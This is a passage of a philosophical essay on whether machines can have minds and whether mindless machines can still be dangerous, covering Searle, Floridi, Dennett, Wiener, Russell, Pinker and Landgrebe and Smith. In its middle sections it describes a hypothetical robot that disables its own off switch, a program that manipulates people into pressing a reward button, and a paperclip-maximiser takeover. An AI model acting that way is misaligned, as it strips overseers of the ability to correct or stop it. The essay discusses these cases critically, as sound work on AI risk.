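The relevance of this limit to minds is much less clear. The limit concerns which functions a machine can compute, so it would rule out a computer with a mind only if having a mind required computing something beyond the limit. Lucas and Penrose tried to show that human minds do this, but their arguments did not succeed, and Floridi does not attempt to show it. Without that premise, the limit leaves open whether a computer could have a mind.

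Floridi also says that nobody can explain how a conscious mind would arise from a Turing machine. But nobody can explain how one arises from neurons either, and it evidently does. If people had never met a conscious creature and knew only the chemistry of brain cells, they might find a thinking brain just as implausible as Floridi finds a thinking computer. He could answer that people know from their own case that brains have minds, but not that computers do. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before believing that a computer has a mind, but it is not evidence that no computer ever will.

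In 2016 Floridi went further, writing in the *Financial Times* that a Turing machine has "no understanding, no consciousness, no intuitions" and less intelligence than a mouse. If this is true of every Turing machine that anyone could build, then true AI on a computer is impossible, and Floridi has adopted Searle's position without Searle's argument. He could still say, as Searle did, that true AI is possible in some other kind of machine. If it is true only of the machines built so far, it does not by itself support a forecast about future ones.

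### A calculation longer than the universe

Floridi's comparison with a calculation that would outlast the universe makes his claim sound more precise than it is. We can show that such a calculation is hopeless by dividing the number of steps it needs by the number a fast computer performs per second. To show the same of true AI, Floridi would need to estimate how many steps it takes to run a mind or to find the right program, and he does neither.

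Existing estimates are not on this scale. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, so a mind can fit into a very small amount of matter. Somebody might still show that a digital computer would need astronomically greater resources to do the same job. Dennett attempted something like this in 1987 when he speculated that neurons compute with molecules. But Floridi's complaint is that people lack knowledge, and that lack can't be quantified and might last forever or end next year.

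### Who has to prove what

Floridi's argument is stronger if read as a point about the burden of proof. A machine with a mind has never existed, so people who predict one need to give a reason to expect it. He says he would change his mind if somebody could point to something in computer science that made superintelligence even remotely plausible. The record of past predictions supports his caution. MIRI quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and the predictions were strongly biased towards an arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

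Predictions of strong AI are especially hard to defend. Someone who predicts human-level AI can point to tests that machines once failed and now pass. Predicting strong AI also requires explaining why passing those tests would amount to having a mind, and Searle's opponents have never agreed on an explanation.

But if the other side has no good reason to expect true AI, it follows only that one should not expect it. Floridi goes further and calls it utterly implausible, which is also a prediction and needs its own support. Brooks did the same. He said that no one knew when human-level AI would arrive, then told everybody to relax because, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Kaj Sotala, one of the researchers behind the study of predictions, pointed out that the study supported confident pessimism no more than confident optimism.

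Floridi has criticised experts who say that true AI is "not yet" possible, because he thinks that if they were right, people ought to panic at once. His reassurance therefore depends on true AI *never* arriving. But he shows only that nobody knows how to build it, which is just as compatible with "not yet" as with "never".

### Dennett on gall bladders and films

Dennett also thought people had made too much of mere possibility. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, Dennett (1994) complained that the debate about conscious robots had taken place in a "factually impoverished arena", where philosophers discussed only what is possible in principle. He doubted that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way that people are, but he thought the reasons were more interesting than the prediction. They might be deep, if robots necessarily lacked some ingredient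 of consciousness, or trivial, if conscious robots cost too much. He gave the example of a gall bladder, which nobody will ever build atom by atom even though it is nothing more than a collection of atoms.

He found no deep reason he could accept for thinking that a machine could not be conscious. He rejected the idea that consciousness needs an immaterial ingredient, since science had explained magnetism and reproduction without one. He also rejected the idea that being manufactured prevents a thing from being conscious. An atom-for-atom copy of you might not be entitled to your belongings, but he thought it nonsense to deny that it would have feelings.

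Dennett found the practical reasons more respectable. One was his earlier worry that only organic tissue might be fast enough, and another was that writing an adult mind by hand might be too much work. He compared this to making *Schindler's List* by computer animation, without any actors. Every frame is only a grid of grey dots, so in principle animators could produce each one. In practice it is much easier to film actors, because they supply an enormous amount of detail that nobody has to draw. Similarly, the only practical way to make a conscious robot might be to build an infant and let it learn. Software can now generate short, realistic scenes without actors, but it learned to do so from a huge stock of filmed scenes, which fits Dennett's point.

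Dennett was then working with Brooks and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a robot that was meant to grow up like this. It had arms, a head, camera eyes and a brain of 64 small computers, but no legs. The team hoped it would learn to look after itself and perhaps to speak, but they did not set out to make it conscious. Dennett later said that Cog was never close to conscious, although its eyes followed people around the room and some students began to discuss their obligations to it.

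He considered whether complexity alone might rule out a conscious robot. A person consists of trillions of parts, and if consciousness needed all of them, building one robot could take more than the planet's entire scientific resources for thousands of years. "And who would pay for it?" he asked. But he thought this reason dubious, because engineers often find simple substitutes for complicated organs. An artificial heart valve, for example, works well and is far simpler than a natural one. He saw nothing to prevent the same approach from working, crudely, for the brain. He thought an artificial brain was as possible in principle as an artificial heart, but much harder to make.

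### A bridge across the Atlantic

By 2019 Dennett relied mainly on reasons of the kind he had once called trivial. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) contains the transcript of Dennett's debate with Chalmers in New York that March. Dennett said that people could build a bridge across the Atlantic but would not do so in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be foolish. He thought that conscious AI must likewise be possible, since people are conscious and are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots". But he said "we're not going to see it", because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and the artificial ones would not be as good.

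In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) argued that building artificial agents would also be a mistake, because people need intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues. Tools have no rights and no feelings to hurt. An artificial agent would be hard to hold responsible for anything. Dennett had once challenged his students to design a robot that could sign a contract on its own behalf. The difficulty was how to punish the robot if it broke the contract. Prison would hardly bother it, and taking it apart would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software. He wrote that such robots, like Superman, would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise.

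Dennett also thought that the work had barely begun. He compared the task with building Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had taken centuries of combined work and used thousands of times more energy than a brain, yet in the debate he put it at less than one per cent of a conscious, intelligent AI. Watson turned out to be a poor guide to what would come next. Dennett said it was not good company, but within a few years language models could hold the general conversations that it could not. They came from training on large amounts of text and did not require centuries of further work on Watson. This casts doubt on estimates of difficulty that assume engineers will keep using their current method, though it does not show that language models are conscious.

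### Chalmers on incentives

Chalmers agreed with much of this, including that human-level AI would not arrive within twenty years, and said only "Maybe" to its arriving this century. But he did not think people would choose to make only tools. Dennett wanted AI to be like a map program, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to you. Chalmers replied that car makers had already added a button that makes the car follow the route itself, at least on motorways. He expected the same to happen in finance and war, where those who wait for a human decision will lose to faster rivals. Brockman records that he thought autonomy was "going to be very hard to avoid" because the incentives were so strong.

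Chalmers also answered the objection that nobody knows how to build a mind. Programmers had once written rules for chess by hand, but newer programs learned the game by playing it. He argued that learning and artificial evolution could lead to minds that nobody had designed. If one of these systems became as good as people at designing AI, he expected it to surpass them within a year or two and then design something better than itself. This is Good's argument with a suggestion about where the first machine might come from, and it still depends on the gains not shrinking too quickly from one machine to the next.

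Dennett did not deny that the pressures exist, and said that if they led to genuinely autonomous AI, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". This is an odd remark from someone who predicts that such AI won't happen because it is undesirable. People often do things that leave everybody worse off, particularly when anyone who held back alone would lose by it.

To some extent, though, Chalmers and Dennett were predicting different things. Chalmers called a system autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and he doubted that it would have to be conscious. Dennett used "autonomy" to mean something like free will. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question about systems that pursue goals very competently without being conscious, Dennett agreed that they could exist. An army may want a weapon that chooses its own targets, but it has no obvious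 reason to want one that has feelings. So the incentives Chalmers described make human-level AI more likely, but they make strong AI more likely only if consciousness arises as a by-product.

On Dennett's own theory, companies might produce conscious machines as a by-product of making more capable ones. He told Russell that human consciousness depends on being able to examine one's own internal states, then to examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. Later that evening he said that really intelligent creatures stop and think when they face a problem for which neither instinct nor training has prepared them, and that this requires the same ability. Companies will pay a lot for machines that can deal with unfamiliar problems. Dennett also thought that unconscious processes can do much of what people do by conscious thought, so companies might get the abilities they want without making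 machines conscious. But he gave no reason to be sure that they would stop before that point. Chalmers does not think that a capacity for self-examination explains consciousness, so on his view the by-product is less certain.

### Principle, ignorance and incentive

Searle, Floridi and Dennett all gave reasons not to expect a computer with a mind like ours, but their reasons conflict, so combining them does not strengthen the case. Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for a mind, which would make strong AI impossible, not just implausible. Dennett thought the right program could be enough, so he and Searle cannot both be right. Floridi's claim that true AI on a computer is possible requires Searle to be wrong about computers, yet Floridi borrows from Searle to explain why it is implausible.

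New discoveries would also affect their conclusions differently. Better programs would not change Searle's, because he thinks no program would be enough. Floridi's depends on what people know, so it could become outdated as soon as somebody found a method that worked, even if nobody understood why. Dennett's depends on what people want and what it costs, and both can change without any discovery about minds.

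Dennett's bridge is therefore a better comparison for "possible but implausible" than Floridi's endless calculation. It is obvious why the bridge will not be built, and the explanation does not depend on anyone's ignorance. But the prediction is less safe for AI. An Atlantic bridge would be useless until it was finished, and a second would cost about as much as the first, whereas developers can sell AI at every stage of its development and copy a finished program for almost nothing. So Dennett's prediction holds only if every group able to build a conscious machine decides against it, for as long as anyone has the means, and none builds one by accident while making something more useful.

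## Whether a machine must understand in order to be dangerous, 1960 to 2021

Dennett expected people to go on building tools rather than conscious machines, which is reassuring only if mindless tools cannot do the kind of harm that people fear from conscious machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that mindless tools could do such harm.

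### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with programs that played draughts. Such a program scored each possible move on factors like the number of pieces won. Between games it used its records to work out which scoring would best have separated wins from losses, then adopted that scoring. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors to score but could not foresee how it would play.

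Wiener expected the human brain to remain superior to these machines at some level for a long time. But a machine can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, and it may finish before anyone has worked out what it is doing. If a factory's program aims only at making as many bottles as possible, the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the game's rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might destroy the country while winning by those rules.

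Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Trouble arises when a machine's purpose differs from ours and we cannot step in quickly enough. So Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Being able to stop a machine is little use to someone who doesn't know that they need to. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no sense of his position from them. The bottle factory is an imperfect example, since most owners would notice six months' worth of unsold bottles. The argument doesn't require the machine to want anything or to understand what it is making.

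### From no mind to no danger

Searle reached the opposite conclusion in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His argument was roughly this:

1. Computers are not conscious, so they have no real beliefs, desires or motives.
2. A machine that set out to destroy us on its own account would have to act on beliefs, desires and motives of its own.
3. So no computer will set out to destroy us on its own account.

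Searle accepted that machines can kill. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as saying that it is easy to imagine somebody programming robots to kill every human they recognise. He also accepted that only behaviour matters for many purposes, since nobody cares whether the computer flying a plane is conscious, but he held that malice requires more than behaviour.

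The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014). He said that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He gave the example of Google, which had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe although nobody suspected the cars of malice. He also said that a program whose goal is to get people to press a button marked "good" may do so by changing the people, if that is easier than doing good work. He added that competitors who use such machines against each other will probably be careless about these dangers.

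In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström granted Searle's first premise and attacked the second. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle reproduce all of a brain's outward behaviour. Such a computer would need something inside it that functioned like desires, which Häggström called "z-desires" (the "z" stands for "zombie"). A chess program that improves by playing against itself, for example, may develop a z-desire to put both rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to. On Searle's view the program doesn't really want the rooks there, but it still puts them there and beats its opponent.

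This answers the second premise well by showing that a machine doesn't need real desires, but it doesn't show that any machine will acquire a z-desire to wipe out humanity. The chess program can choose only among chess moves, so nothing it learns will lead it to act outside the game. Häggström also uses Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine that kills people because they might interfere with its making paperclips. That machine can choose from far more actions, but whether anyone could build it is a separate question.

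### Competence without malice

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Few people hate gorillas, but people clear the forests gorillas live in to get timber and farmland. Bostrom thought a machine much more capable than us might threaten us in the same way.

Stuart Russell developed the point in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He had been warning about superintelligence since 2014, when he wrote an article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. Russell asks readers to imagine examining a program and finding that, if anyone runs it, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning whether the program will also be conscious would give them no reason to change their prediction.

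He also explains why a machine might resist being switched off without any fear of death. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, because somebody might switch it off on the way. If it disables the switch first, it has a 99 per cent chance. A program that simply picks the action most likely to produce coffee will disable the switch. (The percentages are invented, but any difference in the same direction would have the same effect.)

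Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot's plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 point on average. If the robot waits for approval, the owner will block the plan whenever it is bad, and the average rises to 7. Leaving the owner in charge is therefore better by the robot's own estimate. But this works only if the owner can tell a bad plan from a good one in time, which Wiener feared people would be unable to do.

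### Stupid mistakes by clever machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker believes that computation can explain intelligence, so he does not share Searle's reason for dismissing the danger. He gives two others in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. The first is that being smart is not the same as wanting something. People like to dominate their rivals because natural selection made them that way, and other intelligent things need not be the same. This is a fair reply to films about power-hungry robots, but it does not address the coffee robot, which has no interest in power for its own sake.

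Pinker's other reason is that stories like the paperclip one contradict themselves. They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can rearrange atoms but can't work out what people meant by "make paperclips". Pinker says interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

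His two reasons do not fit together well. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could work out exactly what its makers meant and still do something else. Swindlers, for example, often understand their victims' wishes well. So understanding people does not make a machine safe unless its makers also get it to care about what they want, or at least to act as if it did.

Pinker is more persuasive about testing. He points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks, because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. But this method requires accidents to happen first, so it is useful only if the early ones are small enough to learn from.

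### Who is responsible

Searle's position is more attractive as a view about responsibility than as a prediction. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine takes him to mean that computers endanger us only as fires and nuclear reactions do, when people misuse them. A machine without motives cannot be guilty, and threatening or shaming it is pointless. People who say "the computer decided" may be excusing someone who is responsible. It is better to ask who chose the objective, who sold the system, and who could have stopped it.

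Dennett's remedies therefore also focused on people. He suggested licensing the operators of powerful AI systems, as governments already license pharmacists and crane operators. To get a licence, a candidate would have to find the weaknesses in a system that seemed to understand, in a sort of reversed Turing test. Manufacturers would have to list the questions their systems could not be trusted to answer, and would pay heavy penalties for leaving any out. He also called humanlike touches in software false advertising.

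Hibbard and Russell could accept all of this, because a machine can be dangerous without being responsible for the harm it does. A forest fire has no will, and a camper may be entirely to blame for it, but it can still burn down a town. Levine also writes that computers will have no objection if we write instructions to keep them under our control. But the coffee robot disables the switch without having any objection to being controlled.

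### Floridi's toaster

Floridi describes machines that are "no cleverer than a toaster" yet outperform people in ever more tasks, including predicting what people will do. He still calls worries about superintelligence "laughable", citing the lack of any prospect of true AI. But if machines can do more and more without a mind, it is unclear why lacking one should limit the harm they can do.

Floridi would probably answer that the danger comes from people. He says that the problem is H.A.L., "Humanity At Large", rather than HAL, and that people may misuse digital technology in ways that harm much of humanity and the whole planet. Wiener similarly wrote in 1950, in a passage that Dennett quotes, that machines "helpless by themselves" might help one group of people control everyone else. Dennett's own example was forged recordings that nobody can tell from real ones.

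Pinker doubts that technology makes much difference to this kind of misuse. Governments jailed and guillotined thinkers in the age of quills, and the most technologically advanced countries tend to score highest for democracy and human rights. This shows that technology does not turn free countries into dictatorships, but better surveillance could still help a government that already wants to jail its critics.

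The bottle factory fits Floridi's answer only if "misuse" includes honest mistakes. In that case he and Russell largely agree about the cause, since Russell also blames people for giving machines the wrong objectives. But laws that deter criminals do little to prevent honest mistakes, and telling people to worry less about what machines might do doesn't help much either.

Floridi could also say that a machine without understanding works only in surroundings that people have prepared for it, as an industrial robot does in its factory. That would limit the damage it could do. Pinker relies on a similar limit when he writes that a superintelligent system would be an "impotent brain in a vat" unless people gave it control of the physical world. But by Floridi's own account, people are preparing more and more of the world for machines.

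### Clueless machines with authority

Dennett also thought that fear of superintelligence was a distraction, but machines' lack of understanding did not reassure him. In his short Edge essay *The Singularity*, he warned against giving machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards" authority far beyond their competence.

He thought people would reach this point by a series of sensible steps. It would be silly to do long sums on paper when you have a calculator, or to memorise a train timetable that is on your phone. If a program diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, doctors ought to use it whether or not it thinks, and one who overrules it invites a malpractice suit. But people tend to credit such a program with more understanding than it has, so they ask it to do things it was never designed for and trust the results. They also lose the skills they would need if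 it stopped working.

In The Hedgehog Review, O'Gorman finds the same fault in Searle's reassurance. People often treat computers as though they had beliefs and desires, even if they have none, and O'Gorman thinks this is already a greater danger than superintelligence.

Dennett's argument does not count against using machines that lack understanding. A thermometer understands nothing, but a doctor who ignored it and felt the patient's forehead instead would be a worse doctor. The danger comes when people cannot see where a machine's competence stops, which is usually easier to judge in a person. A doctor who can diagnose rare diseases will almost certainly notice if the patient is a shop-window dummy, whereas a program might return a diagnosis with high confidence.

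Language is an especially misleading guide to competence. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues (2021) argued that a language model strings together words according to how they combined in its training text, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to fluent sentences coming from people who mean something. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation didn't look wrong, and people who couldn't read the Arabic had no way to check it.

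Researchers disagree about whether language models have any access to meaning, but the warning does not depend entirely on the answer. Somebody who writes well about medicine usually knows some medicine, partly because it is hard to learn to write like a doctor without learning what doctors know. A program can acquire the style with only part of the knowledge, or none of it, so its style is weaker evidence that it knows medicine. A program that did understand medicine could still be wrong, but its mistakes would probably be more like a doctor's, and doctors would know where to look for them.

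### Artificial stupidity

The computer scientist Mark Bishop agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing, and with Penrose that they lack mathematical insight. He still concludes, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, that they may threaten humanity's existence. He doubts that a robot with no goals of its own would try to conquer us, but he worries about weapons that choose when to fire, because of what he calls "artificial stupidity".

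Under the laws of war, a soldier must tell fighters from civilians, keep any response proportionate, and judge whether force is necessary. Bishop quotes an example from a Human Rights Watch report in which a frightened mother runs towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and shouts at them to stop. A human soldier would probably recognise what was happening, but a machine might detect two armed people and a third charging towards it.

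The report also quotes the claim that a system without emotions could not predict anyone else's. That claim is too strong, because a program can predict something without experiencing it, as weather programs predict rain. But recognising this scene does require knowing something about mothers, children and toys, and how they relate to one another. A weapon without this kind of understanding would be more dangerous, whether or not it was conscious. Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and the maker of a South Korean border robot pointed out that its product never falls asleep. A fair comparison would require knowing how often soldiers and robots each shoot the wrong person.

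Bishop also worries about machines reacting to each other. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software to set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million in about 52 rounds. The actual price reached $23,698,655.93.

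Nobody bought the book, but Bishop fears that armed robots on both sides of the Korean border might turn a minor incursion into a nuclear war in much the same way. The South Korean robots he describes were under remote human control, so his warning is about what might come next. A person setting the book's price by hand would have stopped long before a million dollars, but so would a program with one extra line to cap the price, without understanding anything about books.

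### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a simple failure nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, described what happened in an order of October 2013:

1. Knight wrote new code for its trading system. The code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.
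2. A technician copied the new code to seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked.
3. When the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server with the switch on, and Power Peg started.
4. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. But Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count in 2005, without testing Power Peg again, so it kept going.
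5. Looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

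No one would call this software AI, let alone say it had a mind. It carried out instructions too fast for the people in charge to work out what was wrong, and their attempt to fix the problem made it worse, as Wiener had warned. The case also supports Searle on responsibility, since the regulator fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards. An obvious remedy was an automatic limit on how much the system could trade.

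### Where a lack of understanding matters

Another worry is that machines might replace people altogether without being conscious. Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to benefit from them, and called it a Disneyland without children. Vinding notes in *Consciousness* that people often treat whether a superintelligence would be conscious as an open or even irrelevant question. The answer doesn't affect whether the coffee robot disables its switch, but it matters a great deal to whether a future without people would be worth anything.

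| Worry | Example | What a lack of understanding does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a wrong objective | Wiener's bottle factory | A lack of consciousness leaves it unchanged. A poor grasp of the situation raises the risk of blunders but lowers the risk of elaborate plans. |
| Misplaced trust | A diagnostic program used on cases it was not built for | Raises it, because people expect fluent or skilful systems to know when something is wrong. |
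| Misuse | A government spying on its critics | Leaves it mostly unchanged, but raises it where the job once needed many people, some of whom might have refused. |
| Runaway interaction | The $23 million book | Raises it, because no one involved notices that the result is absurd. A simple limit can often do this instead. |
| A future without conscious beings | Bostrom's Disneyland | A lack of consciousness raises it, since that is what the worry is about. The other kinds of understanding make no difference. |

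If Searle's first premise is true, his argument removes the fear of a machine that hates us, but none of these five worries involves hatred.

### How unlikely is "utterly implausible"?

Even if Floridi is right that true AI is utterly implausible, people might want to take precautions because the harm could be so great. This leaves open how unlikely a catastrophe would have to be before they could ignore it.

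American regulators usually value a life saved at around $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth 8 × 10¹⁶ dollars. At that value, a billion-dollar precaution that would reduce the chance of everybody dying by a tenth is worth its cost if the original chance was more than about 1 in 8 million. If it would reduce the chance by only a thousandth, the threshold is about 1 in 80,000. Floridi doesn't say whether "utterly implausible" means a chance above these figures or far below them.

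Governments pay attention to some very small risks. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. Astronomers still look for such asteroids, and for smaller, more frequent ones. They can estimate these chances from craters and known asteroids, but nobody has similar evidence about superintelligence.

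The main objection to the calculation is that somebody has to make up both the chance of catastrophe and the amount by which the precaution would reduce it. If we allow made-up numbers, the same reasoning can justify almost anything, because we can always offset a tinier probability by imagining a bigger disaster. A stranger could demand your wallet by claiming that he will otherwise destroy a trillion inhabited planets. Pinker complains that disaster scenarios are easy to invent in "the probability-free zone of our imaginations", and he thinks they can do harm. In his view, fear of suitcase nuclear bombs encouraged governments to collect records of people's phone calls, with no significant benefit to security.

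This objection is right that a small invented probability is no evidence of danger, but it applies equally to people who dismiss the danger by inventing an even smaller one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that an argument for a tiny probability may be mistaken. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the argument's figure. These numbers are also invented, so they don't measure how likely a disaster is. But they suggest that anyone who claims odds of one in a billion needs an exceptionally reliable argument, and Floridi's argument from ignorance is not that reliable.

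The chance that a machine causes a catastrophe is the chance that one with a mind does so plus the chance that one without a mind does. Even a reliable argument that machines will never have minds would reduce only the first. To reduce the second, Floridi would need to show that machines without minds will never be capable enough, or have enough control, to cause a catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with his view that they outperform us at more tasks every year.

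## Attempts to prove that human-level AI cannot be built, 2022 to 2025

Floridi based his conclusion on what people do not know, so a single discovery could overturn it. A proof would be much harder to overturn, and from 2022 onwards several researchers tried to prove that human-level AI cannot be built. Their arguments are about what machines can do, so they apply to human-level AI but not to strong AI.

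Lucas had argued that a machine with all of a mathematician's abilities would be a contradiction. According to most of the newer arguments, such a machine involves no contradiction but nobody could find or build one, which is closer to Floridi's position.

Proofs that a problem is hard often cover only the worst cases. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest route through every possible list of cities, but delivery firms still plan good routes because real addresses are not the worst case and a slightly longer route will do. A proof that machines are limited would therefore support Floridi if it covered every case or the cases that typically arise, but not if it covered only the worst cases.

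### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out their argument in order to attack it. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. Computers can only run mathematical models.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a model that predicts what the brain will do.
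3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

A "complex" system here is one that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes how it works over time, and behaves differently in different contexts. Landgrebe and Smith count every living thing as a complex system, and turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, because its many parts follow strict rules that an engineer can write down.

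Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely mainly on one property of such systems, which is that they are not ergodic. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching a single case for long enough tells you the average over all cases. They use a gamble as an example of a process that is not. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, so on average it grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while a typical player has about 50p. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

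They argue that a learning program finds patterns in past examples and is mathematically guaranteed to do as well on new ones only if those come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases. They say that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the mix keeps changing and the guarantee never applies.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee the program will work, but this does not show that it will fail. A doctor who moves to another country has no guarantee either, and usually copes. Their example of the gamble also weakens their case. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program of a few lines can simulate it perfectly, so being non-ergodic is not enough to make something impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. But then some other feature of those systems must make them impossible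 to model, and the argument from ergodicity does not show what it is.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith's book conflates the claim that nobody knows a mathematical method for fully modelling complex systems with the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim and compare it to the halting theorem, but Rapaport finds no proof of that kind in the book, only evidence for the first. They wrote that the new mathematics required would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists had ruled it out. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

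In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe the obstacle more precisely. They claim that nobody will ever obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute a brain's workings. For a physical simulation, these would include the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They do not claim that the workings would be uncomputable if somebody knew them, so their claim is about practical implausibility, although they still call human-level AI mathematically impossible.

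Some people argue from physics that human-level AI is possible. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If that includes brains, human-level AI is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that it doesn't help anyone who lacks the equations needed for the simulation. This seems fair. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open, changing environment. But no person can do that either, so a simulated person who was equally bad at it would still have human-level intelligence.

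Rapaport also objects that engineers may not need a model of the brain. He distinguishes emulating something, which means copying how it works in detail, from simulating it, which means producing the same results by any method. Premise 2 assumes that human-level AI requires emulation. People differ greatly in intelligence, and he cites the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro's remark that a machine need only fall somewhere within the human range.

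Rapaport also argues that a model does not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof could make them, but nobody holds human drivers to that standard, and Rapaport would compare the number of serious accidents instead. He thinks imperfect models may even be necessary, since an animal that tried to take account of everything around it could never act. He also notes that the book's examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, both of which people build.

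Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. Dreyfus had similarly warned that AI researchers were climbing a tree to get there. Rapaport accepts that statistical learning alone may be too short a ladder, but other methods might do better or work in combination with it.

Landgrebe and Smith consider programs that learn, and accept that a language model is a partial model of a complex system, good enough for mostly correct grammar. They also predict that fair tests will show machines unable to cope with sequences of word-fragments that were absent from their training text. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any paragraph-long question is a new sequence, and language models answer such questions all the time. They may mean that machines will fail in new *kinds* of situation, which would be a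 better prediction, but someone would have to specify beforehand which situations count as new.

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the 2026 paper arguing that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that developers used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which inflates their scores. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws that make scores too low, including tests that rejected correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test does not show that models lack the ability, and that the audits do not establish their thesis.

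Their thesis is meant to cover every machine anyone could ever build, but their arguments cover only perfect models made with present mathematics.

### A problem for Dr. Ingenia

Landgrebe and Smith also answer an argument based on the power of neural networks. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes over a limited range of inputs. If human behaviour is such a function, some network would behave like a person. But the theorem only shows that the right network exists, not that training will ever find it.

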